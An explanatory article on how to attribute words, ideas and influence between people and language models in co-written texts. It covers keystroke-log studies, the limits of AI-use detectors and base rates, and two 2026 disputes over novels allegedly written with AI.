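# Attributing contributions and influence in human-AI co-writing

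## What can be attributed in a jointly written text

In human-AI co-writing, a person and a language model both contribute to one text. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The model may finish the writer's sentences as she types, answer her requests in a chat window, draft whole passages, or revise what she has written. Such texts raise the questions of who produced which part and whether the model changed what the writer says or believes. Counting the model's words partly answers the first question but hardly helps with the second.

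Suppose someone is writing to a local newspaper in favour of free buses. She types "Our town should make its buses free because", and an autocomplete assistant suggests "it would reduce traffic congestion and lower emissions". She accepts the suggestion, finds it stiff, and rewrites the sentence as "Our town should make its buses free because fewer people would drive, so the roads would clear and the air would get cleaner." She typed 21 of the 23 words, and only one "would" and the "and" remain from the suggestion. But the argument that free buses take cars off the road came from the assistant. Without the suggestion, she would have written about her neighbour, who skips clinic appointments because she cannot pay the fare.

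### Words, ideas and positions

She wrote nearly all the words. The model supplied the reason, though she decided to keep it. She held her position, meaning the side she takes on the question, before the model offered anything, and she still holds it. If the grey text had read "only once it has found the money", and she had agreed and written a letter in favour of waiting, her position would have changed too, but her share of the words could have stayed just as high.

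The opposite arrangement is at least as common a worry. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, imagine a peer reviewer who reads a paper closely and finds its flaws: a proof that breaks down when n = 2, a baseline that ran with a different learning rate, a missing reference. She then has a model expand her notes into a full review. They also imagine a reviewer who works out an argument in her native language and has a model translate it, so that every English word comes from the machine. A tool that estimates the fraction of model-written text would probably return a high figure for both reviewers and a low one for the letter about buses, which gets the source of the ideas backwards in all three cases. (The first reviewer is a slightly less clean case than the second. A model that turns four notes into a full review has to find context and structure somewhere, and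 some of that is content.)

Unlike words, ideas and decisions don't come in countable units, so anyone who wants to attribute them has to choose a unit first. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) uses the requirement, the smallest condition on the finished product that can be checked by itself, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a day's itinerary for Manhattan. Its method, CoTrace, uses a language model to split a conversation into single actions and give each one a role. An action that proposes a goal, an idea or a requirement is a shaper, and one that carries out a task or produces output is an executor. The language model then judges whether each action has a direct, an implicit or no connection to each requirement, and CoTrace turns these judgments into scores. A speaker's contribution to a requirement as shaper is the sum of the scores of that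 speaker's shaping actions.

Kim and colleagues score contributions by role to distinguish two students whom a teacher could not otherwise tell apart. One student types every word of an essay, but the AI proposes the thesis and restructures the key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and has the AI do the typing. The scores can distinguish them only if someone kept the conversation.

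### Contribution and influence

Each party's *contributions* are the words, ideas, structure, and decisions to keep or reject material that it supplied to the text. Contributions are events that took place, so someone who watched the whole session and could also see what the writer was thinking could in principle list them all.

The size of a contribution is a poor guide to its importance. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, cite research on people who correct machine translations, which found that the number of characters an editor changes is an imperfect proxy for effort, because a small edit can take a lot of judgment and a large one can be mechanical. Inserting "not", for example, adds one short word but can reverse a sentence's meaning. Some contributions don't change the words at all. Do and colleagues study audio description, the narration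 that tells blind viewers what is on the screen. An editor may leave the model's text alone and change when the voice speaks, whether the video pauses for it, or whose voice it is. Their index of contribution counts these changes too.

*Influence* is the difference between what the writer says or believes after using the model and what she would have said or believed without it. The second half of that definition describes something that never happened, which is why influence is a counterfactual quantity. The general form comes from the theory of causation in statistics. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* defines the effect of a treatment on one individual, at one time, by comparing two outcomes: the outcome under the treatment and the outcome under the alternative. In the notation of that paper, with *i* for the individual, *t* for the treatment and *c* for the comparison condition,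 there is an effect if

*Y*(*i*, *t*) ≠ *Y*(*i*, *c*),

and one natural measure of its size is the difference *Y*(*i*, *t*) − *Y*(*i*, *c*).

Suppose the letter writer uses the assistant and afterwards rates her support for free buses as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If she would have answered 5 without it, the model's influence on her opinion is 1 point. No one can observe that 5, because she can't write the same letter for the first time twice. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls this by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. It holds for every individual, because even a perfect recording of a session would contain only one of the two outcomes.

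Researchers therefore need a stand-in for the missing outcome, and there are three in common use.

A comparison group is the best of them. The researcher randomly assigns some writers to an assistant and others to none, or to an assistant that argues the other side. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average answers estimates the average influence. But the result applies only to the group. An average of zero could mean that the assistant moved nobody, or that it moved half the writers up a point and the other half down a point, and the letter writer can't learn from the experiment which half she is in.

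A simpler way to estimate the model's influence on a writer's view is to ask her for it before she starts and again after she finishes. But writing can change a person's mind even without a model's help. Gero, Calderwood and colleagues (2022), in *A Design Space for Writing Support Tools Using a Cognitive Process Model*, recall the long-standing view of writing as a mode of learning, in which the writer keeps reflecting on the ideas she is trying to express. If that is right, the difference between her two answers combines the effect of the model with the effect of writing itself.

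The last stand-in is a matched text, either one written for the same task without the model or the same essay before the model changed it. It matters most when the evidence is resemblance. Two letters about free buses will share "fare" and "traffic" whoever wrote them, so similarity between a writer's text and a model's suggestion proves little by itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) therefore measures similarity in two texts by each participant, one written with an AI suggestion and one without, and counts only the extra similarity in the first as adoption. It also splits adoption into shared vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning, and feeling about particular aspects of the topic. The letter writer would score low on vocabulary and high on meaning.

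Sharma and colleagues also use a baseline, but theirs is what the model would have produced without the writer, whereas influence is measured against what the writer would have produced without the model. They have a model write a document from the task description alone, then measure how much of the real document's content they must remove before the rest is no more surprising to the model than its own attempt. The clinic story would score high on this measure and the traffic argument low, since almost any model will bring up traffic. The traffic argument would score just as low if the writer had thought of it entirely by herself, because the method measures what a text adds to the answers the model would readily give.

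Kim and colleagues use the term "indirect influence" when one party's action gives the other the context for a new requirement, as when the assistant asks a clarifying question and the user replies with a constraint. CoTrace establishes that the question came first and bears on the constraint, but the user might have stated that constraint two turns later anyway. Indirect influence is therefore a kind of contribution, despite its name.

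### Which steps of writing a model can take over

The letter writer lost her clinic story because the suggestion arrived while she was still looking for a reason. If she had already had traffic in mind, the same suggestion would only have saved her some typing. Describing that difference requires an account of what writers do, and most research on writing tools uses the one developed by Linda Flower and John Hayes.

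Flower and Hayes (1981) divided writing into planning, translating (turning thoughts into language) and reviewing. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) builds on this model and restates it as six processes. It splits planning into generating ideas, organizing them and setting goals, splits reviewing into evaluating and revising, and keeps translating as a single process. The processes don't follow a fixed order. A writer may stop halfway through a sentence to plan the rest of it, and may return to her goals after reading the result. The psychologist Walter Kintsch, who wrote about the same processes in 1980, also described writing as beginning in the writer's mind, where the topic and the intended readers prompt a search of memory that turns up material.

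Studies of AI assistance often use a four-part version of the model. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, list a proposer that comes up with ideas, a translator that puts them into language, a transcriber that gets the language onto the page, and an evaluator that judges the result. They credit the list to the 1981 paper, but transcription was added later. Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, recalls that he and his colleagues left it out of all their models until 2001 because they shared the common belief that adults type and spell too automatically for it to matter. Including transcription is useful for analyzing co-writing because it is the one step that every kind of assistance can take over and the one that a count of typed characters measures.

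*Inline suggestions* appear at the cursor, usually after a short pause. Accepting one always saves transcription. Gero and colleagues point out that it also supports translating if the writer already knew what she wanted to say, and planning if the completion gives her a new idea. An observer can't tell these cases apart, because the pause and the accepted text are the same in both. Bhat and colleagues argue that the timing makes the second case more likely. A writer who has stopped typing is often in the middle of proposing something, and a finished sentence on the screen shifts her from proposing her own idea to evaluating whether she agrees with the suggestion.

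*Chat drafting* can take over proposing, translating and transcribing all at once, but how much it takes over depends on the request. If the writer asks only for "a letter in favour of free buses", she contributes a goal at the start and a judgment at the end. If she then changes the draft only lightly, the result is *delegation*, in which the model has written nearly all of the text. If her request includes the clinic, the neighbour and the price of the fare, she does the proposing herself. The order of work matters too. *PeerPen* (2026), on messages of support between people with mental health problems, argues that we can't understand authorship just by asking how much text came from each side. A writer who first says what she means and then has the AI strengthen it plays a different role from one who tidies up the AI's draft, even if the two messages contain the same mixture of words.

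On Hayes's account, *AI revision* can take over every step of writing, including the decision about what counts as a problem, even though it looks like the most modest kind of help. Hayes dropped revision as a separate process from his model of writing because he came to see it as a complete act of writing in miniature, in which the reviser detects a problem, plans a solution, puts it into language and transcribes it over the old words. He adds that revisers define the task differently, for instance by aiming at accuracy or elegance, or by attending to spelling or to the organization of the whole. A writer who asks a model to "make this better" leaves that definition to the model, whereas "correct the spelling" settles it. If the model then treats the clinic story as too personal for a newspaper, it may replace the writer's reason while improving her prose.

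### Kinds of evidence

*Process evidence* is evidence about how a text came to be, as opposed to the finished text itself. Its most detailed form is the keystroke log, a time-stamped record of every insertion, deletion and cursor movement. A log of the letter could show the *provenance* of each word, meaning where it came from and how it changed, and that the traffic argument followed the suggestion. It would not show the clinic story, which was never typed. Logs also miss copying by hand. If she had read the argument in a chat window on her phone and typed it out, every character would look like hers. Version histories are less detailed, and a pasted paragraph looks much the same in them whether it came from a model or from her own notes.

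With only the finished letter, an investigator can use just its content or *stylometry*, which infers who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of style, and the rewriting has removed most of the style. The other option is to ask her. Only she knows about the clinic, and a week later she may have forgotten it and sincerely believe that traffic was her point all along. Do and colleagues also warn that the authorship people perceive can differ from what they contributed, and that writers may claim a text they don't feel they own.

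| Evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Keystroke log | Who entered each character, when, and what happened to it afterwards? |
| Version history | What changed between one saved draft and the next? |
| Finished text | Do the wording and content resemble what a model produces? |
| Writer's own account | What did the writer intend, notice and regard as her own? |
| Experiment with a comparison group | Did the model change what people say or believe, on average? |

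## CoAuthor: recording where every character came from

The most direct way to learn who supplied each part of a text is to record the writing as it happens. Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) did this in *CoAuthor* for 63 people who wrote with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They published the logs as a dataset of the same name, which other researchers have used to calculate exactly how much of each text came from the model.

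Lee and colleagues recruited the writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten of the twenty writing prompts were story prompts from a Reddit forum, such as one in which the ninety-second little pig builds a house out of depleted uranium. The other ten were opinion prompts from *The New York Times*, such as whether college athletes should be paid. Each session lasted at least ten minutes and paid $2.50. Whenever the writer pressed the tab key, the editor showed her up to five continuations by GPT-3, none longer than a sentence. She could choose one to add to the end of her text, or ignore them all and keep typing.

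The editor kept a keystroke log, which included the writer's requests for suggestions and a snapshot of the text at every event. *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), which analyses how these sessions unfold over time, counts 17 pieces of information for each event. The editor also logged the source of each insertion as "User" for the writer or "API" for text from GPT-3, so anyone with the log can look up where a sentence came from.

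The finished texts averaged 418 words. On average, writers asked for suggestions 11.8 times per text, accepted one 72.3% of the time, and wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. But Lee and colleagues had told them to collaborate with the system and had excluded anyone who ignored it in a qualifying round. So we can't infer from the remaining 27% how much people let a model write when nobody has asked them to use it.

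The average also hides large differences between writers. Lee and colleagues scored how evenly the writer and the model took turns:

equality = 1 − |*h* − *m*| / (*h* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of stretches the writer typed and *m* the number of suggestions she accepted. The score is 1 if the two numbers match and 0 if one party supplied everything. One writer averaged about 0.45 across her sessions and another less than 0.1, whereas the scores varied much less from prompt to prompt. Habit seems to matter more than topic.

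Lee and colleagues also looked for contributions from GPT-3 that the 27% leaves out. They found accepted suggestions that brought a new name into the text and checked whether the writer used the name again. In stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a name, and writers reused one in five of these names. In essays, the figures were 7% and 14%. In a story about a shapeshifter, GPT-3 introduced a "Dr. John", and the writer then had her hero take a job at Dr. John's clinic to fill in while the doctor was on vacation. She typed that part herself, so the log records every character of it as hers, including the name. Counting names gives only a lower limit on GPT-3's influence, since most ideas don't include a name.

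### Replaying a session

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, replayed the CoAuthor logs to follow each character from its arrival to the end of the session. They used a *provenance buffer*, a copy of the text in which every character is tagged with its origin. They count 1,447 sessions, compared with 1,445 in the original paper.

A program replays the log in order. For each insertion, it places the new characters at the recorded position in a text buffer and tags each one as human or AI. For each deletion, it removes the characters at the recorded position and counts how many of each kind it removed. At the end of the log, the buffer matches the finished text, and the program counts the remaining tags.

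Suppose a writer types 60 characters, accepts a suggestion of 40, deletes 10 characters of that suggestion and types 20 more:

| Event | Human characters in the text | AI characters in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Types 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Accepts 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Deletes 10 of the 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Types 20 | 80 | 30 |

The text now has 110 characters, of which 30 came from the model, so the AI share is 30/110, or 27%. *Survival*, the fraction of the model's inserted text still there at the end, is 30/40, or 75%. If she typed another 2,000 characters, the AI share would fall to about 1% but survival would stay at 75%. If she had deleted 10 of her own characters instead of the model's, the text would be the same length, but the AI share would be 36% and survival would be 100%. So the program needs the position of each deletion as well as its size.

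Writers in the CoAuthor sessions deleted 7.2% of the characters that came from the model and 9.6% of those they typed themselves. Davalos and Zhang point out that the low deletion rate for AI text could reflect sensible choices as well as uncritical acceptance. The suggestions were short, the writer had picked each one herself, and she typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting it, long enough to read it. She also had little reason to polish the story, since she earned $2.50 whether or not she revised it.

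Davalos and Zhang found the opposite pattern in programming, where only 13.7% of accepted autocomplete suggestions survived intact. They suggest that code gets more scrutiny because it fails visibly when someone runs it. That may be right, but the programmers were also different people, doing different tasks and receiving longer suggestions, and Davalos and Zhang had to measure survival differently because their logs were coarser.

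The share of a suggestion's characters that a writer keeps, whether high or low, is a poor measure of whether its ideas survive. The writer of the letter about free buses kept 8 of the 47 letters in the suggestion about traffic (17%) but kept its entire argument.

The tags can also mislead when a model rewrites a person's text. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, logged 77 American college students who wrote an essay on automation with ChatGPT in a panel beside the editor. They counted words rather than characters and calculated a Human Contribution Ratio:

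HCR = (HA − HD) / [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)],

where HA and HD are the words the student added and the words of her own that she deleted, and GP and GD are the words she pasted from ChatGPT and the pasted words she deleted. Applied to the example above, the formula gives 80/110, or 73%, which is just the other side of the 27%.

Most students scored close to 0 or close to 1, but the low scorers had worked in very different ways. Fourteen students, whom Jelson and colleagues call Vibe Writers, had ChatGPT write the essay and pasted it in almost untouched. Another eleven, the Drafters, wrote their own draft, then replaced it with text from ChatGPT, often a rewrite of that draft. A student who writes 300 words, has ChatGPT expand them to 350 and pastes the result over the original gets an HCR of 0, even if the thesis and all the examples are hers.

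Jelson and colleagues therefore added a Human Edit Ratio, which counts what people did along the way:

HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD).

For the student with the 300-word draft, this ratio is 600/950, or 63%. The Drafters averaged 0.64 and the Vibe Writers 0.06, so the ratio does separate them, but it counts her 300 words twice, once when she types them and again when she deletes them. It measures keyboard activity. A student who took her ideas from ChatGPT's answer but typed the essay herself would score close to 1 on both ratios.

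*Who Asked for This?* (2026) objects more generally that a label of "human" or "AI" can't show how proofreading, revising and rewriting shaped the same passage one after another. A provenance buffer has this weakness too, since its tag identifies whoever last supplied the characters. A complete log would still contain the earlier versions, but someone would have to read them.

### Pauses and bursts

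Source tags are available only when the model is connected to the editor. If the writer pastes text or copies it by hand from somewhere else, the editor can record only the timing.

Researchers who study writing divide a log into *bursts*, which are stretches of typing without a long interruption. A P-burst ends in a pause, conventionally of at least two seconds, and an R-burst ends when the writer goes back to revise. The two-second threshold is meant to separate pauses for thought from the ordinary gaps between keystrokes. It is about fourteen times the typical gap in CoAuthor's collaborative sessions, which was 0.144 seconds.

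Davalos and Zhang compared the model's insertions with the writer's own bursts in the 1,253 sessions that had at least three AI insertions. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very long bursts, was 67.8 characters for AI insertions and 35.7 for the writer's bursts. The difference was fairly consistent across sessions, with an average 1.13 times its standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. But the AI's average insertion was longer than the longest 5% of the writer's own bursts in only 19% of sessions, so most writers sometimes produced bursts that long themselves.

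The size of the difference also depends partly on how long a pause must be to end a burst. The figure of 1.13 rises to 3.73 if the threshold is half a second and drops to 0.52 if it is three seconds, because a longer threshold joins more of the writer's typing into a single burst without changing the model's insertions. The AI's chunks were still larger at every threshold that Davalos and Zhang tried.

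Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) had shown earlier, in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, that timing can sometimes expose copying by hand as well. They collected 4,992 argumentative essays from crowdworkers before the release of ChatGPT, then picked 500 good ones and paid other crowdworkers to retype them word for word. For each of these essays, they had two logs of practically the same text, one from the person who composed it and one from a person who copied it.

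The composers' logs looked very different from the copyists'. Composers' pauses averaged 1.65 seconds and copyists' 0.75, counting every gap of at least 0.2 seconds. On average, composers inserted 308 characters into text they had already written, while copyists inserted 11. Composers also deleted 115 words, compared with 17 for copyists. A random forest, a program that takes a vote among many decision trees, classified the logs with 99% accuracy, making three mistakes on the 300 essays held back for testing.

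Crossley and colleagues describe two essays labeled as original that the program classified as copies. One writer had made no insertions and the other only three, and one of them had deleted nothing. They may have planned every sentence before typing it. Crossley and colleagues also mention that the essays had no spelling or grammatical errors and that GPT-3 was already available, so the labels may have been wrong.

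The 99% figure applies to distinguishing people who composed text from people who were told to copy it verbatim. The detector in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) did less well, with accuracies of 75% to 86% in tests specific to one condition and 52% to 81% in tests across conditions, where the lowest result was little better than chance.

### Delegation and ordinary help

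Davalos and Zhang wanted to know whether timing could distinguish three kinds of session: writing with little or no AI, ordinary collaboration, and delegation. CoAuthor provided examples of the first two. They classed the 194 sessions in which the writer accepted fewer than three suggestions as little or no AI (in 56 of these, the writer accepted none) and the remaining 1,253 as collaboration. CoAuthor could not provide examples of delegation because GPT-3 never offered more than a sentence at a time.

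So Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 sessions in which one to three pasted blocks made up 90% to 98% of the document. The simulated writer then read through the text and changed 3% to 12% of its characters, at a pace taken from a real writer. Davalos and Zhang trained a random forest on eight measurements that require no source tags, including the size of the largest burst, the frequency of pauses and the proportion of text deleted.

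The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of sessions put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of sessions belonging in a category that were found). A perfect score is 1.

| Kind of session | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no AI | 194 | 0.610 |
| Collaboration | 1,253 | 0.940 |
| Delegation (simulated) | 400 | 0.998 |

The program mistook only one of the 1,447 real sessions for delegation. Because 87% of the real sessions were collaborative, a program that recognised delegation perfectly and called everything else collaboration would score 0.93 for collaboration, close to this program's 0.940. The 0.610 is more informative, because it shows that the program had trouble telling ordinary help from almost none.

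One reason is that modest use of AI doesn't make a log look more like a pasted essay. The typical largest burst was 242 characters in sessions with little or no AI and 167 in collaborative ones. Writers who used the suggestions paused about twice as often, presumably to request and read them, which would have broken up their typing. Davalos and Zhang regard the confusion as desirable, since a student who uses AI in a permitted way shouldn't set off an alarm. But it also makes timing of little use for attributing contributions in the range where most of the interesting cases lie.

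The near-perfect score for delegation needs more caution because Davalos and Zhang built the sessions themselves, with nearly all the text arriving in a few large blocks, and then found them easy to spot. They acknowledge that the separation is "partly by construction". They also write that no public dataset records people pasting AI text wholesale and editing it lightly, but NIRVANA had appeared five months earlier, and its fourteen Vibe Writers did roughly that.

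Those students would make a better test. One of them had ChatGPT write the essay, add a brief personal view and contrast it with the other perspectives in the assignment. The student then pasted in the result at the end of the session and changed nothing. The simulated writers paste first and then spend a long time polishing, so a program trained on them would learn to detect a polishing phase that this student skipped. A rule based only on the size of the paste would easily detect this case. The Drafters would be an even harder test, because their logs contain both a real draft and a large paste.

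Honest writers can produce the same pattern without any AI. Davalos and Zhang list drafting in another editor, dictating, returning to work done offline and pasting a teacher's template, all of which make a large block of text appear at once. Writers can also forge timing, which is also a problem for sealed writing records that rely only on timing.

### What a flag is worth

Davalos and Zhang also tried a much simpler rule, which flags any session whose largest burst exceeds 511 characters. It caught 97% of the simulated delegation and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. A teacher who sees a flag needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that this particular student delegated the essay. That depends on the *base rate*, the share of all texts that are delegated. If the base rate is *b*, the probability that a flag is right is

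0.97*b* / [0.97*b* + 0.017(1 − *b*)].

If 5% of 10,000 essays are delegated, the rule flags 485 of the 500 delegated essays and about 162 of the other 9,500, so about three-quarters of the flagged essays are delegated. If only 1% are delegated, it flags 97 of the 100 delegated essays and about 168 of the other 9,900, so most of the flagged students did not delegate their essays.

| Base rate | Correct flags in 10,000 | False flags in 10,000 | Chance that a flag is right |
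|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 168 | 37% |
| 5% | 485 | 162 | 75% |
| 18% (the Vibe Writers' share in NIRVANA) | 1,746 | 139 | 93% |

Even these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy. The 1.7% rate of false flags comes from short browser sessions, in which hardly anyone would have dictated or drafted elsewhere. If 5% of honest students write in another program and paste the result, the rate rises to about 6.6%. With a base rate of 5%, the chance that a flag is right then drops from 75% to 44%.

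The random forest appears to do better. It caught almost all delegation and made one false flag in 1,447 sessions, so about 94% of its flags would be correct even if only 1% of sessions involved delegation. But one error is too few to estimate the false-flag rate precisely. The data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, which would lower the 94% to 72%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the sessions come from only 63 people and the released data don't identify them. Davalos and Zhang therefore couldn't prevent the random forest from training on some of a writer's sessions and being tested on others.

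Base rates also don't transfer easily between settings. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that the proportion of survey answers written with a language model's help ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Getting help with a survey answer is different from delegating an essay, but a rule that is nearly always right on one platform could still be wrong half the time on another.

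A keystroke detector cannot easily supply the missing base rate either. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used one to estimate AI-assisted cheating in three studies with 928 participants on Prolific. According to Davalos and Zhang, that tool misses people who mix AI text with their own, so its count would be incomplete.

Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag may start a conversation between teacher and student but can't establish misconduct. They want students to know in advance what the software logs and to see the same timeline as the teacher. They also want schools to measure false flags separately for different groups before using such a system, because people writing in a second language pause differently. Kumar, who develops keystroke detectors at Bucknell University, is more optimistic that typing patterns are hard to imitate, but also says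 the method isn't ready to decide cases by itself.

### Editing a machine's draft

The writers in CoAuthor composed a text and the model added to it. In other co-writing, the model often writes a complete draft and a person then edits it. The AI share in that case starts at 100%, and the log records what the person changes.

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran an experiment of this kind on the abstracts of 45 published computer science papers. They had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, write a second abstract for each paper from extracts of its text. They then paid 297 people with a background in the field to edit three abstracts each. Each editor received either human or AI abstracts, and some in each group were told the source. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their version.

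Hazra and colleagues measured the changes by *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

| Draft | Source undisclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 245 | 210 |
| Written by people | 310 | 248 |

When editors didn't know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts, apparently because they found them more readable. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI abstracts more. When editors knew the source, the gap shrank to 37 characters, which was small enough to be due to chance.

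The human abstracts are a useful check on the high survival of AI text in CoAuthor. An abstract usually runs to more than a thousand characters, so editors left most of the text alone whether a human or an AI had written it. People may defer to a finished draft, particularly when it describes someone else's research and they have seen only extracts from the paper. High survival of AI text is therefore weak evidence that people especially trust AI.

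Edit distance compares only the starting and final versions of a text, so if an editor writes a new sentence and then deletes it, the distance is zero. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used keystrokes to study what happened in between. They dropped 22 sessions in which the editor seemed to have used AI, which left 869 logs with 236,033 edits. They grouped the edits into bursts, starting a new one when the editor paused for more than two seconds or jumped to another part of the text. They sorted the bursts into four families: expansion (adding text), pruning (removing it), substitution (replacing it in place) and restructuring (reworking whole sentences or more).

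Among editors with at least a master's degree, knowing an abstract's source changed the kind of edits they made. When they learned that it came from AI, the share of restructuring fell by 16 percentage points and that of substitution rose by 19. When they learned that a person had written it, restructuring rose by 11 points and substitution fell by 18. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text that makes editors unwilling to rework it in depth. But editors hunting for machine-sounding words in the AI abstracts would have left much the same logs, so keystrokes can't show which motive they had.

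Da Silva and colleagues also scored the abstracts on 25 measures of style, grouped into five qualities. Before editing, the AI abstracts made it clearer who does what and had better-built sentences, while the human ones were more coherent from sentence to sentence. Editing made the AI abstracts somewhat more economical and somewhat worse at showing who does what. The original differences between AI and human abstracts remained, even though the editors' work is plain in the logs. Reviewers accepted between 71% and 77% of the edited abstracts in each of the four groups.

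## Writing certificates and two novels disputed in 2026

Hardly any novelists keep keystroke logs, so one accused of using AI has to rely on whatever evidence remains, such as old drafts, notes and messages to friends. Two first-time novelists, Jerry Falade and Thélyson Orélien, faced such accusations in 2026. Both deny that a model wrote their books, and nobody has publicly established how much of either text, if any, came from a model.

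### What each side could show

Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Fourteen publishers competed for his crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, reportedly offered more than $2 million for it and a second book. Then an editor accused him of using AI to write parts of the novel, according to *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), a report from the Texas public radio station KWBU. His agents withdrew the manuscript on 29 July. In an email to publishers, seen by *The Guardian* and quoted in People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), they wrote that they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had evolved.

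The agents had trusted Falade's assurance that he hadn't used AI "as a resource in the writing or editorial process", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), a commentary on the news reports. When they asked him again, they found parts of his account had changed. They did not write that a model had produced the book. Falade called himself "completely innocent" in an interview with the journalist Jeff Sneider, which Illingworth quotes in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026). He says nobody asked him about AI and he never agreed to let anyone run the book through a detector. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI for research but not to write the book. He believes he attracted scrutiny partly because he is black.

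The agents haven't explained what changed their minds. Plagiarism Today considers it significant that they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. So they probably had serious doubts, but they could be wrong, and agents also have a reputation with publishers to protect.

SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that Falade's own evidence consists of time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. He says that the story, characters, scenes, humour, structure and voice all came from him. A dated draft shows that a version of the text existed by a certain day, but not how it was written, because a model could have produced the draft or any of the changes since the previous one. The messages may be better evidence of where the ideas came from. If he described the plot to a friend before the chapters existed, no model invented it while drafting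 them. But the editor's accusation was about the prose, so showing that every idea in the book was his wouldn't answer it.

A later dispute shows that drafts may do little to dispel suspicion of AI use. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country* and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to support her denial, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Her agent had seen eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but still wrote in a letter to colleagues that there was "a significant question-mark" over the book. The publishing commentator Kathleen Schmidt reposted the letter.

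The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") began with a test of the finished text. Orélien was born in Haiti and lives in Quebec, where Boréal published the novel in the spring. Grasset published it in France in August, and on 2 September it reached the first selection for the Prix Goncourt, a leading French literary prize (Joseph, *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the Goncourt*, 2026). An anonymous account on X then accused Orélien of having written it almost entirely with AI. Journalists tested his prose again (Bock, *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*, 2026), and the detectors contradicted one another (24matins, *Prix Fnac 2026*, 2026). Orélien rejected the accusation, and both publishers stood by him. The Académie Goncourt dropped the novel from its selection on 25 September, which RTL's *Un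 roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026) describes as a precaution to protect the prize.

In October Orélien sent the press a letter through Grasset. He again denied writing the novel with AI but admitted to past plagiarism, according to The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026). The plagiarism may affect how far people trust his word, but it isn't evidence about whether he used AI. His publisher acknowledged at that point that it had no proof about AI use, as Fragasso-Marquis reported in *Utilisation de l'IA* (2026). A few days later Boréal confirmed that he had stopped trying to compile evidence that he hadn't used AI, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software.

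On 21 October Boréal ended its relationship with Orélien. It announced that new information indicated the use of AI "in the writing process", although he had repeatedly assured the publisher that he had never used it to create the novel (La Télé, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*, 2026). The new information was reportedly traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's working files, the details a program stores alongside a text (Fabris, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, 2026). Orélien replied the same day that he had used AI for "research" (Bossa, *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches après sa rupture*, 2026).

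Boréal's statement and Orélien's could both be true. As Legouge points out in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (2026), the traces don't yet show precisely what the AI did. Metadata might link a file to an AI tool whether the tool looked up a date, corrected the spelling or drafted a chapter. Falade's case is similarly unclear, since he and his agents may also disagree about whether research belongs to "the writing or editorial process". A publisher that wants no AI use at all needs to ask its authors different questions from one that only objects to AI-written prose.

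### A session in Humanly

A record made during writing can show how the words got into the document, which drafts and metadata leave unclear. *HUMANLY* (2026), by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, presents Humanly, a platform that records the whole writing session and turns the record into a certificate the writer can show to others.

Suppose a teacher assigns the letter about free buses as homework. She first chooses a *writing policy*: she can turn the AI off, allow it only to polish text, allow only chat, or allow both. She can also block pasting, set a time limit and a length, supply sources to read, and cap how much AI each student uses. Humanly saves these settings with the session, so anyone who examines the letter later can judge it by the rules that applied when it was written. Someone writing for herself can choose her own settings.

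The student sees the rules and then writes in Humanly's editor, which logs her typing, deletions, replacements, copying and pasting. It also logs when she leaves and returns to the workspace.

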